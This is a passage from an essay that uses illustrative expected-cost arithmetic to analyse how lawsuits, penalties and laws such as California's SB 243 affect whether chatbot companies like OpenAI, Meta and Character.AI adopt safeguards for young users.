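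Here the expected cost is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the company launches. It might then hire a psychologist who persuades it that the real probability of harm is 5%. Or the courts might become stricter, so that the same harm would cost it $300 million.

| Estimated probability | Cost to the company | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $1 million | Launch |
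| 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Launch |
| 1% | $300 million | $3 million | Launch |
| 5% | $300 million | $15 million | Hold back |

The psychologist and the courts together stop the feature, but neither has any effect alone. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of this decision came from ignorance and what percentage from incentives.

The cost of a harm also determines how probable a warning has to show it to be. If the harm would cost $100 million, the psychologist must convince the company that its probability is above 10%. If it would cost $300 million, anything above 3.3% is enough. Few people could have used the studies available in 2022 to defend an estimate of 10% for a grave and rare harm.

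Knowing about a risk can be enough to make a company act when the remedy is cheap. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 million and halves the probability of a harm that would cost the company $100 million. If the company believes the probability is 1%, the safeguard saves an expected $500,000, which is less than it costs. If a psychologist persuades the company that the probability is 5%, the expected saving rises to $2.5 million, and the safeguard is worth buying even without pressure from the courts. Break reminders seem to be a cheap remedy, so profit doesn't easily explain OpenAI's delay in adding them unless managers feared that they would noticeably reduce usage.

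These numbers are all invented, and managers rarely decide this way. Many would refuse to endanger a child for any amount of money. The formula also includes only the costs that the company pays. If a harm does $300 million of damage to families and the company expects to pay a third of that, it will launch a feature that it would have held back if it had to pay for all the damage.

### What has raised the cost?

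OpenAI faced no lawsuit over a user's death until August 2025. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 complaints filed against it on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Eight came from states, four from individuals who say its products harmed them, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Geo News puts the number of private suits in the dozens. Some now concern the deaths of people who never used ChatGPT. The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, for instance, alleges that the chatbot fed the delusions that led her son to kill her and himself.

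Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, calls the eight state suits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. The suits came as OpenAI was preparing to go public, when investors look closely at legal risks. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections for young users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

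The states also want OpenAI to give up profits it made from young users who came to harm. This would be a weak deterrent if harm is rare, even though it seems to target the incentive directly. In the invented example, losing the whole $10 million in the 5% of cases that end in harm adds only $500,000 to the expected cost. Large penalties would deter more. Oregon, which sued in November, is seeking $2 billion, though it may not be awarded that much. A large payment would also hurt OpenAI more than Meta, because OpenAI still depends on investors for billions of dollars.

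A New Mexico case against Meta suggests some limits on what courts can do. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge said he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm or its endless scrolling because of the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects companies from liability for what their users publish. Section 230 may protect chatbot makers less, because a company's own model writes the replies. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the same judge did order Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its chatbots.

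Lawsuits can also discourage the research that critics want. The lawyers who won in Los Angeles said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. A cautious executive might conclude that it is safer not to study harms, since staff psychologists could be called to testify. A study that raises the estimated probability of harm also raises the cost if harm occurs, because a jury may punish a company more severely for ignoring its own findings. Negligence law partly corrects for this, since a company can be liable for risks it should have known about. An outside auditor like the one Meta accepted is probably a better answer, because the company cannot avoid the findings by choosing not to do the research.

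Legal costs have less effect on a company with little to lose, so lawsuits may deter the makers of small companion apps least. A start-up worth $50 million cannot pay $100 million, so raising the bill to $300 million changes nothing for its owners. Character.AI agreed to settle with five families and later filed for bankruptcy, so its remaining creditors must compete for whatever is left.

Competition also discourages restraint, because a company that limits its chatbot may lose users to one that doesn't. Turley expressed that fear in his "Code Orange". The Meta settlement is meant to deal with this problem. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the default limit for minors falls from two hours to one and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the settlement's success depended on the other platforms following. No comparable agreement binds the chatbot companies.

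A law can bind all competitors at once. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A single $1,000 award is small, but 100,000 of them would cost companies $100 million. The reminder requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an average active user of Character.AI spends two hours a day on it and might never see a reminder.

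China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 was more ambitious than California's law because it would have required companies to intervene when users showed signs of dependence. Such a rule would give companies a legal reason to consult psychologists, because they would have to decide what dependence looks like.

It is harder to say whether any of this has made users safer. OpenAI says that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when it reminds them to (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). Nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. Instagram's similar feature, "Take a Break", is a reason for caution. During the August trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam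 Mosseri, of publicly promoting it when very few teenagers used it.

Repeating the audit of goodbyes would be a cheaper and more independent test. De Freitas and colleagues carried it out before SB 243 took effect, so other researchers could send the same apps the same goodbyes and compare the replies. With 200 goodbyes, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall at Character.AI from 26.5% to 15%. They could not be sure that the law had caused the fall, because companies often change a product everywhere at once, leaving no other state to compare with California. But if the rate had not fallen at all, it would be hard to argue that the new costs had influenced the people who design the characters.
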